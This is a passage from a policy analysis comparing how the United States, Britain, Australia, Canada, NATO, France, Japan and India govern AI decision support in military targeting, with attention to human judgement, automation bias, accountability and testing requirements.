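Removing the exclusion would not change that by itself. If an operator made the final selection, the software would count as semi-autonomous and still be exempt from the review. The review requirement depends on how much the software may do without a human, so the operator's approval would exempt it even if she gave the decision little thought. The software would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and interfaces, though, which would be a real improvement.

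CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. That system would include software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, which would bring much of the river-line example within the directive. Someone would still have to decide which software to include, since a program that schedules fuel deliveries also helps a brigade to fight.

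### "AI-first"

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy that directly addresses decision support. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out several steps towards a goal with little prompting) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, is meant to make deterrence more dynamic, which extends AI support to the strategic level.

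Each project has a single leader, who is accountable for delivery and must show progress every month. The strategy doesn't specify who is accountable when a commander acts on an AI agent's bad advice, and it doesn't name any human biases.

Its discussion of machine error is just as limited. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment normally means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. He also ordered a schedule that would put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of public release. A commander learns when to doubt a tool partly by using it, and each new model could make some of that experience out of date.

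A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can "waive non-statutory requirements", and its targets include obstacles in testing and certification. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so this wording appears to let the board waive the directive's testing rules. The strategy does not mention the directive.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he directed the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, a demand central to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. His memorandum omits the five principles of 2020. Hegseth didn't repeal them, but he ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, so officials may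 reasonably wonder which text prevails.

How the department measures success could affect commanders more than the slogans do. It is to base future funding mainly on how much people use each AI system and on the system's effect on the mission. A tool that officers trust too much would score well on usage. Unless the measure of mission effect counts wrong targets, officers get no credit for rightly rejecting a tool's advice.

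### When AI initiates and a human monitors

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, its official procedures for deciding what American forces fire at. It did not publish the revision, though it isn't classified, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the revision from Bloomberg News, whose reporters read it. Their account appears in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* and, with official replies, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

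According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

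Much depends on what "actions" covers, which the published quotations do not make clear. If the software sends a drone for a second look at the wood while the colonel watches, the change is modest and might even prevent a mistake. If it sends the fire order to the artillery, she has to notice any error and stop the order before the guns fire. Doctrine does not authorise a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would still cover one that selected and attacked targets by itself, but it would not cover much of what happens before the shot.

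The same document warns about what it envisions. It says that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not supply. It also says forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This describes automation bias without using the term, and neither version of the directive mentions the problem. The remedy in the published quotations, though, is little more than caution. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking.

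US commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. They answer for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for compliance with the law of war. Holding them responsible becomes harder to justify as machines initiate more actions, because a commander would answer for the timing of an action she did not start.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements describe the present, and could be true in 2026 even if the doctrine prepares for something else. The first also leaves open which operational decisions count as critical. The Joint Staff attributed the revision to several years of exercises, war games and forecasts, and pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm.

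### The June memorandum and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the whole national security apparatus. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and the associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others.

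NSPM-11 goes further than Hegseth's strategy on machine error. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires agencies to test it. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. A training curriculum, due at the same time, must cover AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, so it does not by itself preserve the need for human approval in advance.

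The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It mentions "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Its accountability pillar makes commanders and agency heads answerable at every level for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. That list doesn't include mistaken strikes abroad, although the law of war still applies to them. Agencies must follow the memorandum, but it gives nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court. It requires cabinet members to write policies, but has no guidance on how they should weigh a machine's advice in their own decisions.

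The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review after that. The new version had to respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars. The memorandum did not require it to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Tan described the update as pending, and Adevărul reported after the September talks that it was still unfinished. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest known. A statute requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

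Another task in the same order may matter more for decision support. Officials had the same 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control. Such a policy could set rules for the colonel's planning software without calling it a weapon. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the requirements may never become public.

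### Who oversees whom

Under the 2023 directive, the armed services design and test weapons and certify their operators, while combatant commanders use the weapons. Special Operations Command already has both roles.

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be another exception. He announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities" over drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. The team building the command reports directly to Hegseth. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not pass.

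The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly. If it both develops weapons and helps to fight with them, the same four-star officer could be under pressure to field a system while also having to certify that its operators can judge its output. Review by the under secretaries and the vice chairman would then matter more as an outside check. An updated directive could settle this by giving the command the same testing and certification duties as the services and Special Operations Command.

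The command follows a smaller step towards central control. In July, Hegseth created a "direct reporting" portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, as Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026).

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has also taken on conflicting tasks. Under the 2023 directive, it monitors AI in weapons, advises the secretary and writes guidance on testing. Under the January 2026 strategy, it must also measure how fast projects deploy, rank them by speed and impact, and act as a "Wartime CDAO". Its officials now have to promote rapid adoption while helping to set the tests that might slow it down.

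### The argument over speed

The department's first argument, as Hegseth presents it, is that military AI is a race against rivals, so delay also harms people. A headquarters that needs an hour to find an enemy battery may lose soldiers to one that needs five minutes. The White House adds that competitors are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for oversight, and that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

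Officials also believe that the forces have used too little AI. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) recounts that argument from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". Safety is another argument for fast updates, because a force that takes a year to replace a model has to live with its known faults for that year. The 2023 directive itself requires that designers be able to reprogram weapons quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

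Supporters also expect AI to improve decisions. The targeting doctrine anticipates AI that compares data from several platforms to check whether a report is true. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that connected systems could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a human. This check might catch an error that a tired analyst would miss. In the department's view, the commander gets more options sooner and still chooses between them.

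Critics doubt that the safeguards are keeping up. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Its complaint is more about rights at home than targeting abroad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opposes lethal autonomous weapons altogether and calls them "morally repugnant". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts military uses of AI but considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

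Some of the caution comes from within the military. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops must be "very careful" about how AI influences lethal force, AP reported. He could imagine AI determining targets one day, but only once humans were confident that it would direct violence solely where they intended. Bradley would thus require evidence of reliability before moving faster, while Hegseth's strategy treats testing largely as a possible obstacle. The doctrine called for ethical guidelines but did not provide any.

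The Patriot inquiry supports the critics on one point, since a hurried human decision did not save the Tornado. But the Defense Science Board did not recommend giving up automation after that war, and rapid updates could help deliver the software and display changes its members wanted.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "speed" to mean two things. Hegseth's strategy is mainly about how fast software reaches the forces, while the doctrine is also about how fast a strike follows a detection. A brigade could receive a better image model every month and still give its colonel ten minutes and a second source before she shells a wood beside a village. The argument for quick procurement does not justify giving her less time.

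## What do Britain, Australia, Canada and NATO require?

The British, Australian, Canadian and NATO policies apply to AI in general, not only to weapons, so they cover planning software that the American directive leaves out. If the colonel at the river line were British, her ministry's rules would apply to the software that drafts her courses of action. But most of the duties fall on the people who design, buy and approve a system, and the policies contain much less about the officer who has to decide whether to believe it.

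### Five British principles

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles for all defence AI. "Human-centricity" means assessing a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action. "Responsibility" means establishing who answers for a system and how humans control it. The other three require the relevant people to understand the system and its outputs, reduce unintended bias and harm, and show that the system is reliable and secure.

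Officials recognised that AI can blur responsibility by sorting and filtering what decision-makers see. This applies to the colonel, who never learns which video the software passed over. They responded that the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes is "essential", but didn't explain how a commander could judge information that never reached her.

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set in advance. The ministry's example of preset limits is a ship that may have to open fire faster than a human could react when hypersonic weapons attack it. The ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and does not intend to develop them. How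 much this rules out depends on how the ministry interprets "context-appropriate".

### Who assesses the risk, and who signs

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, turns the principles into duties. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. It covers software such as tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics, but excludes common office software if little depends on what it produces.

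A project team must assess ethical risk at the start, and again whenever a material change alters the risk. The team rates each risk by its likelihood and impact together, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Remaining ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate |
| Major | A body with oversight of all of defence, such as the investment committee |
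| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

The rating counts only the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". This could be a serious weakness for decision support, because the main safeguard is often the person who reviews the output. A team that assumed reviewers would catch 70% of wrong nominations, when they caught only 20%, would underestimate the risk and might seek approval from too junior a body. Part 2 of *JSP 936*, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not generally available to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether the toolkit makes teams test their assumptions about reviewers.

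After a system is approved, senior leaders must keep reviewing the risks and hold evidence for their decisions, and users must take the system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. Each large organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that proper assurance is in place. The organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance every year.

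The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, had appointed these officers by October 2025. The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers don't test systems, certify them or run their deployment, so the colonel could not ask hers to check whether the icons represent real tanks.

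JSP 936 binds ministry staff, but less strictly than its repeated use of "must" suggests. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Systems already in use need only align as far as possible, and a team may tailor requirements it can't meet if it assesses and manages the extra risk. That flexibility is reasonable for a new field, but it means the colonel can't assume that her software has met every requirement. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026.

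### One requirement, from principle to screen

In setting out the principle of understanding in 2022, British officials wrote that personnel may need to know what a system is for, when not to use it and how it might fail. They accepted that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain, but insisted on enough auditing to satisfy the people formally responsible.

The UK Ministry of Defence divided this into separate duties in 2024. A project team must identify every group that deals with the system and work out how much each needs to understand. Every model for real-world use must come with information that lets people judge its risks. This information should include the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. The team must also define the conditions in which the AI works and tell the operators what they are. For the colonel's image model, these conditions might include the seasons,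 terrain and types of vehicle in its test data.

When a system moves from a development body to the Army, the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Another nominated official is responsible for making sure staff who work with AI are qualified. Those who are not yet competent must get training and supervision.

The directive's requirements are weaker for steps closer to the decision itself. Developers *should* give measures of uncertainty that users can understand, so the missing "85%" on the colonel's map would not necessarily break a rule. Staff *should* identify alternative sources of information when AI advises an operator. A subject expert *should* make additional checks when AI supports an important or risky decision. These three measures are optional, although they would probably help the colonel more than anything else in the directive.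 The directive sets no minimum time for any of them.

### Misplaced trust

Neither British text uses the term "automation bias". Their discussion of bias is mostly about skewed data and discrimination, including prejudices that designers pass on to a system without noticing.

JSP 936 does address the problem behind the term. The ministry warns that convincing but wrong answers from language models may mislead operators into poor decisions. It calls for training that helps users "calibrate their trust" and includes difficult cases that force a team to fall back on other ways of working. The foreword, which the ministry says it produced with AI's help, mentions the risks of "misuse or disuse" and so comes close to naming both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

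The directive does not set a test of whether the training has worked. An instructor could include a known share of wrong recommendations in an exercise, then record how many the officers caught and how many correct ones they rejected. The ministry could use those figures in its risk ratings instead of assuming that human review works.

### Studies of command

The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), which considers how people and machines might work together, influenced later policy. The ministry cited it in 2022 when it made such teaming its default approach to AI. JSP 936 lists the note as a reference and also requires teams to analyse which functions go to the human and which to the AI in every mode of operation, and to show that humans remain accountable and in control.

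If the colonel could only accept or refuse a finished plan, the team would have to explain why that still counts as control. However, the duty applies to designers and doesn't cover how a headquarters divides the work among a commander, her staff and their software.

In *Laying the Groundwork*, the ministry also cites a recommendation from CSET's work on military decisions to place responsible AI officers in military units, where they could spread guidance and report incidents. The ministry calls early examples of working-level officers who have a clear route to senior ones "a model for success". An officer like that in the brigade would give an analyst someone to tell about a run of false labels, which would at least start to address organisational failure.

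### Criticism from Parliament

At a UK Parliament committee hearing, a member raised a "lack of leadership or clear direction" and asked who was in charge of defence AI. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, replied that "ultimately it is the Secretary of State" and that Paul Lincoln, the official beside him, ran it day to day. Lincoln then described a policy unit that reported to him and delivery organisations under a general. Their answers did not establish who is accountable when a commander acts on a wrong AI recommendation.

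In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee focused on weapons and asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). This was consistent with its position in 2022, when officials argued that states would struggle to agree on definitions and that technology might make them redundant. The officials preferred to develop norms for how forces use such weapons.

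A definition of fully autonomous weapons can go out of date or encourage designers to build weapons that fall just outside it. But without one, Parliament has no fixed standard for judging the promise not to develop them. A definition wouldn't have helped the colonel much, because she approves each strike herself.

The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of outside experts and officials, which helped write the five principles. It has no power to make decisions, and as of 2022 it had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

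### "Away from scepticism"

On 10 June 2026 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the UK Ministry of Defence's most senior leaders sent staff a letter titled *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. They announced a taskforce to bring AI into areas including intelligence and planning, and warned that Britain would lose its advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries. They also called for a cultural shift "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI".

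Less scepticism could help if officers are rejecting good advice, as the West Point cadets may have done. But the letter does not distinguish doubts about AI in general from doubts about a particular output. An officer who hears that her leaders want less scepticism might hesitate to report a third false alarm in one morning. The ministry also plans to put AI objectives into the staff appraisals of all its civil servants, which could add to the pressure.

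The letter also promises changes that could improve judgement. All major exercises will include AI, with lessons recorded for doctrine, and officer education will cover leadership in AI-enabled operations. The ministry will explore ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly with the government's AI Security Institute. It will also develop a "legal and ethical framework", though the letter doesn't explain how that would relate to the five principles or JSP 936.

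Healey and his colleagues want access to the most advanced American models too. Under JSP 936, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must first be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. This could be difficult if an American supplier replaces its models every few weeks, as Hegseth's strategy encourages, because an assessment of one version may not apply to the next.

### How the other texts compare

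The Australian, Canadian and NATO texts are less detailed than Britain's JSP 936, but each is firmer or clearer on at least one point.

| | Britain | Australia | Canada | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers decision support? | Yes, with examples | Yes, within all defence AI | Yes, with examples | Yes, within all AI applications |
| Machine errors and remedies | Unpredictable, biased or convincing but wrong outputs; testing, monitoring, withdrawal | Unintended bias, harm and failure; testing and incident reviews | Biased data and missed rare events; comparison with expert judgement | Unreliability and bias; principles for nations to apply |
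| Human biases and remedies | Poorly calibrated trust; training | None named; training to match the risk | "Cognitive biases" and over-reliance; no specific remedy | None named |
| Who answers? | People identified at each stage | A named official at each stage | Staff with defined roles | Left largely to members |
| How binding? | Internal directive with room for exceptions | Departmental policy | Strategy | Political commitment |
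| Highest level reached | Ministers, as approvers of risky systems | Strategic decisions | All levels of command | None specified |

### Australia's accountable officer

The Australian Department of Defence released its current policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), in March, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The policy covers AI that supports strategic, operational and tactical decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence, has its own framework.

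Australia differs from Britain mainly in making one person, the Accountable Officer, responsible for duties that Britain spreads across several people. This identifiable official answers for a system at its current stage of life. The officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, choose how much control humans have over it, and make sure that users are trained. When the system moves to its next stage, the officer must explain all this to a successor, and the department must record the transfer. The officer remains accountable for any work they delegate.

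This makes it easier to find out who accepted a model that couldn't distinguish harvesters from tanks. Who answers for a mistaken strike is less clear. The department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who manage equipment rather than fight battles. Yet the policy makes them accountable for a system's "use, decisions and outcomes", while every other official remains accountable for their own contribution. An Australian colonel and a capability manager might both answer for the same strike, and the policy doesn't divide the responsibility between them. The colonel's legal obligations are a separate matter.

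The department sets no minimum level of human control. The Accountable Officer chooses the option that suits the system, which can be a human in the loop, a human on the loop or "machine-machine-teaming". The department also doesn't mention automation bias. Under its bias principle, technology should allow people to detect and correct unintended bias in the AI, but this wouldn't help a commander who trusts a usually accurate system when it is wrong.

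Australian defence scientists had earlier covered the subject in more practical detail. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) grouped its questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and gave project teams a checklist and a risk matrix. It was a research report, not official policy, and the 2026 policy's list of related Australian documents omits it, which suggests its influence was indirect at most.

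The policy is meant to help deliver the National Defence Strategy, which the government has since renewed. In Harvey's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, a retired air marshal sees uses for AI ranging from the electronics in individual weapons to the analysis behind grand strategy, and thinks this reinforces the need for human judgement.

### Canada's firm rule

*The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) says that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", which is the firmest sentence on human control in any of these texts. If this means that a human approves each attack, it would rule out Britain's example of a ship that fires faster than its crew can react. But the strategy doesn't define the phrase or say whether the requirement covers software that recommends a target.

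Canada also goes further than Britain on checking. Its defence leaders wrote that people must "always" analyse AI outputs against expert human judgement, with an awareness of the technology's limits. Britain says that staff *should* arrange expert checks, and only for important or risky decisions. But the British wording is in a directive that assigns duties, whereas the Canadian wording is in a strategy that doesn't say who the expert is, when the check takes place or what happens if the expert disagrees with the machine.

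Canada's strategy does list cognitive biases as a human weakness, alongside fatigue and limited memory, in a table that compares people with computers. The table suggests that AI can make up for such weaknesses, but does not mention that AI advice can itself produce a bias. Elsewhere the strategy warns against "inappropriate reliance" on automated systems and calls for overcoming "institutional skepticism". Those two aims are compatible only if officers can tell which systems to trust.

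In one of the strategy's examples, Canadian researchers trained a model on three years of data from naval machinery. At first, it could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time. It also raised false alarms, but the strategy doesn't report how many. An engineer deciding whether to act on a warning needs both figures, and so would a commander with a list of targets. A false alarm is more serious in targeting, where it could kill civilians instead of wasting an inspection.

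Much of the Canadian system was still a plan in 2024. A new AI centre was to write the ethics principles, the risk framework and the operating practices. Under the strategy, some military uses may fall outside the federal government's AI rules, and senior defence branches are to write guidance for them. That September, defence minister Bill Blair said that AI would not replace humans (Global News, *Canada plans to use AI in military*, 2024). By August 2025, Salt thought the open question was how deeply armed forces would integrate AI, no longer whether they would (*Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence*).

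### How far NATO's principles bind

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). Its six principles of responsible use are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO and its members committed to following these principles in the AI they develop or consider deploying.

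That is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. Even the principle of lawfulness refers to national and international law "as applicable", as quoted in Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, so each member applies it through its own legal obligations. The principle of explainability and traceability resembles Britain's principle on understanding, but NATO does not name an officer who must accept a system's limits.

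The alliance also set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) describes as a forum that helps members put the principles into practice. This role does not give the board the power to stop a member using a system. Its influence could grow if members adopt the certification standard it was developing in 2024, since a shared test would be more demanding than a shared principle. Britain backed that work and said it would use the results in later versions of JSP 936.

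NATO released a revised AI strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI (NATO, 2024). Its priorities include advancing the existing principles and making members' AI systems work together. The alliance did not publish the full text at the time, and the official summary had few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

The difference between a commitment and a common rule matters most when allies share information. Suppose a Canadian brigade receives a target list from an ally's software. Under the Canadian strategy, operational authorities should make sure that AI-enabled information from allies fits Canadian law and policy, and a British brigade would have a similar duty for foreign AI. NATO's principles give either brigade grounds to ask how the ally tested its software, but they don't entitle a brigade commander to an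 answer before she has to decide.

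## What do France, Japan, India, China and Russia say?

France is the only one of these five states in NATO, so it alone has accepted the alliance's principles. The five also publish very different amounts. French and Japanese officials have issued texts for their own ministries, while India, China and Russia have explained their positions mainly in papers for the United Nations. Those papers are good evidence of what a government will defend in public, but not of what a Russian or Chinese colonel must do before ordering a strike, because a colonel's instructions come from headquarters rather than the foreign ministry.

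All five countries replied when the General Assembly, in resolution 79/239, asked states for their views on military AI. The United Nations published the replies in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The Assembly wanted states to concentrate on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, so the replies were a natural place to discuss decision support. But Russia wrote mostly about weapons, and China's one firm rule on human control also concerns weapons.

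| | France | Japan | India | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Ministry instruction (2024), ethics committee opinion (2025) | Basic policy (2024), development guideline (2025) | Evaluation framework (2024), UN reply (2025) | Position paper (2021), UN reply (2025) | Armed forces concept (2022), UN papers (2025 and 2026) |
| Covers decision support? | Yes, at all three military levels | Yes in the policy; the guideline is strictest where AI affects weapons | Only within military AI in general | Only within military AI in general | Briefly, as a way to reduce risk |
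| Machine errors and remedies | Degraded or compromised functions; testing, error reports, retraining | Bias and malfunction; reviews during development | No specific errors; evaluation against five principles | No specific errors; testing according to risk | Faults and unauthorised access; testing, fault tolerance, shutdown |
| Human biases and remedies | Over-reliance; training and a right to disagree | Excessive reliance; design measures | None named | None named | Excessive trust, by cross-reference only; trained operators |
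| Who answers? | Everyone from commander to programmer, in defined roles | Operators and developers, in defined roles | Not specified | "Human", unspecified | The official who orders the use, with states and developers |
| How binding? | The opinion is advisory | Ministry guideline with flexibility | The UN reply is a diplomatic statement | Diplomatic statements | The UN papers are diplomatic statements |
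| Highest level reached | Strategic command | None specified | None specified | None specified | No rank specified |

### The French right to disagree

The most detailed French discussion of a commander's judgement is the Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), written by the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee. The minister appoints the committee's 18 members, who include generals, engineers and a neurologist, but does not have to follow their advice.

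According to the committee, the ministry began its defence AI strategy in 2019, when a task force argued that AI would speed up decisions and help soldiers tell combatants from civilians. An instruction of 18 January 2024 set a strategy for every part of the ministry, to bring AI into use faster. That May, the ministry created an agency, AMIAD, to keep the technology under French control.

One of AMIAD's systems does the same job as the colonel's image model on a small scale. The crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle can't easily watch six camera feeds at once, so the software draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away, even at the edge of a forest. Other systems the committee describes serve higher levels of command, such as one that would help choose a plan by simulating each option against possible enemy moves.

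To guard against misplaced trust, the committee says that commanders and operators must keep the right to reach a different decision from the machine's. They may draw on experience, intuition or a conversation with their staff, and their superiors should recognise their doubts as legitimate. A commander who has doubts should check "whenever possible". British leaders, by contrast, have asked their staff to move away from scepticism.

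Such a right would help a French colonel most against organisational failure, because she could tell an impatient headquarters that questioning the twelve icons was part of her job. It would not give her more time, since the committee sets no minimum time for checking.

Elsewhere in the opinion, by contrast, the committee wants the tool to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when a commander is mentally overloaded and has to decide fast. But an overloaded commander is the least able to notice a bad suggestion. The committee relies on the tool's robustness at that moment, so the safeguard is now the machine rather than the human. This may be unavoidable under a mass drone attack, and the committee accepts that forces must automate some tasks in such conditions. It would be much harder to justify at the river line, because the colonel could wait there.

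Commanders are supposed to manage that difference themselves. Under the committee's guidelines, they should be able to raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances change, and a decision taken at a lower level must be reported upwards. The guidelines set no minimum level of human involvement, but a human must decide whether to accept a risk.

The committee also recommends legal review for more software than the American directive sends to senior review. Although it regards AI as a technology rather than a weapon in itself, it recommends a full legality review whenever the ministry develops AI for a system that its forces use or builds AI into one. It gives particular weight to identification, classification and opening fire. The model that labelled twelve shapes "tank" performs classification, so the recommendation would cover it even if it only put icons on a map.

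To limit machine error, the committee wants systems tested for clearly defined uses and checked again when the system or its use changes. Users should report errors and the conditions in which they occurred, so that engineers can retrain the model. Soldiers should learn to recognise when an AI function is degraded or compromised. They should also keep practising the basic skills they need to fight without it, some of which the Patriot crews of 2003 had let fade.

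The documentation should also let the armed forces justify their use of a particular system to "the political authorities". The committee addresses the political level no more directly than this, and gives ministers no guidance on how to weigh a system's advice when making their own decisions.

The committee holds that responsibility can never pass to the machine. It lists manufacturers, programmers, supervisors, decision-makers and even annotators, the people who label training images, among those whose duties must be defined. If the colonel's model mistook harvesters for tanks because of careless labelling, the investigation could therefore extend well beyond her headquarters. The committee doesn't say how to divide the blame.

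The French government adopted some of this language in its reply to the United Nations, writing that a military leader must be able to use his or her own judgement in verifying that a system's results comply with orders and the law. This is narrower than the committee's right to disagree, because a recommendation can comply with both and still be a bad idea.

### Japan's two routes

Japan's Ministry of Defense announced its first basic policy on AI in 2024 (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024*). The policy identifies seven priority fields, including finding targets, analysing intelligence, and command and control. The ministry hopes AI will help it cope with a shrinking population and new kinds of warfare. The policy's main rule, as quoted in The Decoder's *Japan's defense ministry releases first AI policy*, is that "AI supports human judgment, and human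 involvement in its use should be ensured".

In its reply to the UN, Japan adds the sensible caution that using AI should not become a goal in itself. The Pentagon's plan to fund systems partly according to how much people use them risks making it one.

The ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (June 2025) turns some of the policy into procedure. A project office first asks whether the AI's output affects any destructive function of the larger system. If it doesn't, the equipment counts as low-risk, and the office assesses it without outside review.

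If it does, legal experts and responsible officials examine the concept before the project begins. They check that the equipment could comply with international humanitarian law and that it isn't a lethal weapon operating with no human involvement. The ministry cancels projects that fail this check and classes the rest as high-risk. AI specialists inside the ministry then review the high-risk projects at several points between their start and operational use.

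Japan's guideline leaves unclear how directly a model's output must affect a destructive function for the full review to apply. Suppose the colonel is Japanese and engineers are developing an image model to send coordinates straight to her artillery's fire-control computer. The full review would probably apply, because the output would affect a destructive function. If the model only put icons on a headquarters map, the project office could argue that it was low-risk, even though the colonel might shell the wood because of those icons.

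The reviewers ask whether the design includes measures against "excessive reliance", whether operators can learn how well the system performs, and whether the operator's responsibility has been defined. The same questions apply to low-risk projects, but there the people answering them want the project to succeed.

An appendix lists suggested tools that developers could use to answer, most of them from a kit that the Pentagon's AI office published. One is a nine-question test of how far people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations". The test could reveal that an operator trusts a system blindly or not at all, but someone would have to compare the answers with the system's error rate to tell whether the trust is deserved.

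A second tool would help the colonel more. It gives each prediction a confidence score and an outlier score, which indicates when the input is unlike the training data. Her map shows neither score. The outlier score might be more valuable, because a model trained only on tanks can label a harvester as a tank with high confidence. The ministry offers these tools as examples and doesn't require them.

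Japan has also endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI. Under the declaration, which isn't legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve AI so that they "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Most national policies don't use the term "automation bias". According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, 58 states had endorsed the declaration as of December 2024.

The guideline applies to research and development, and mainly to prototypes. It probably does not cover finished commercial products that the ministry buys, or most of the decisions a commander makes after her unit receives the equipment, although the ministry encourages future users to take part in design and testing. Officials describe the guideline as a living document and allow each project some flexibility. It is firmer than a statement of principles but looser than the American directive.

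### India's five tests of a machine

India's framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI dates from 2024, though in April 2025 the government told the United Nations that it was still developing the framework. The five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

All five Indian principles describe the AI system or its data, not the officer who reads its output. The first of the American principles of 2020, by contrast, is about the people using the AI. An evaluation against the Indian principles might establish a model's error rate, but not how many of its errors reviewers would catch.

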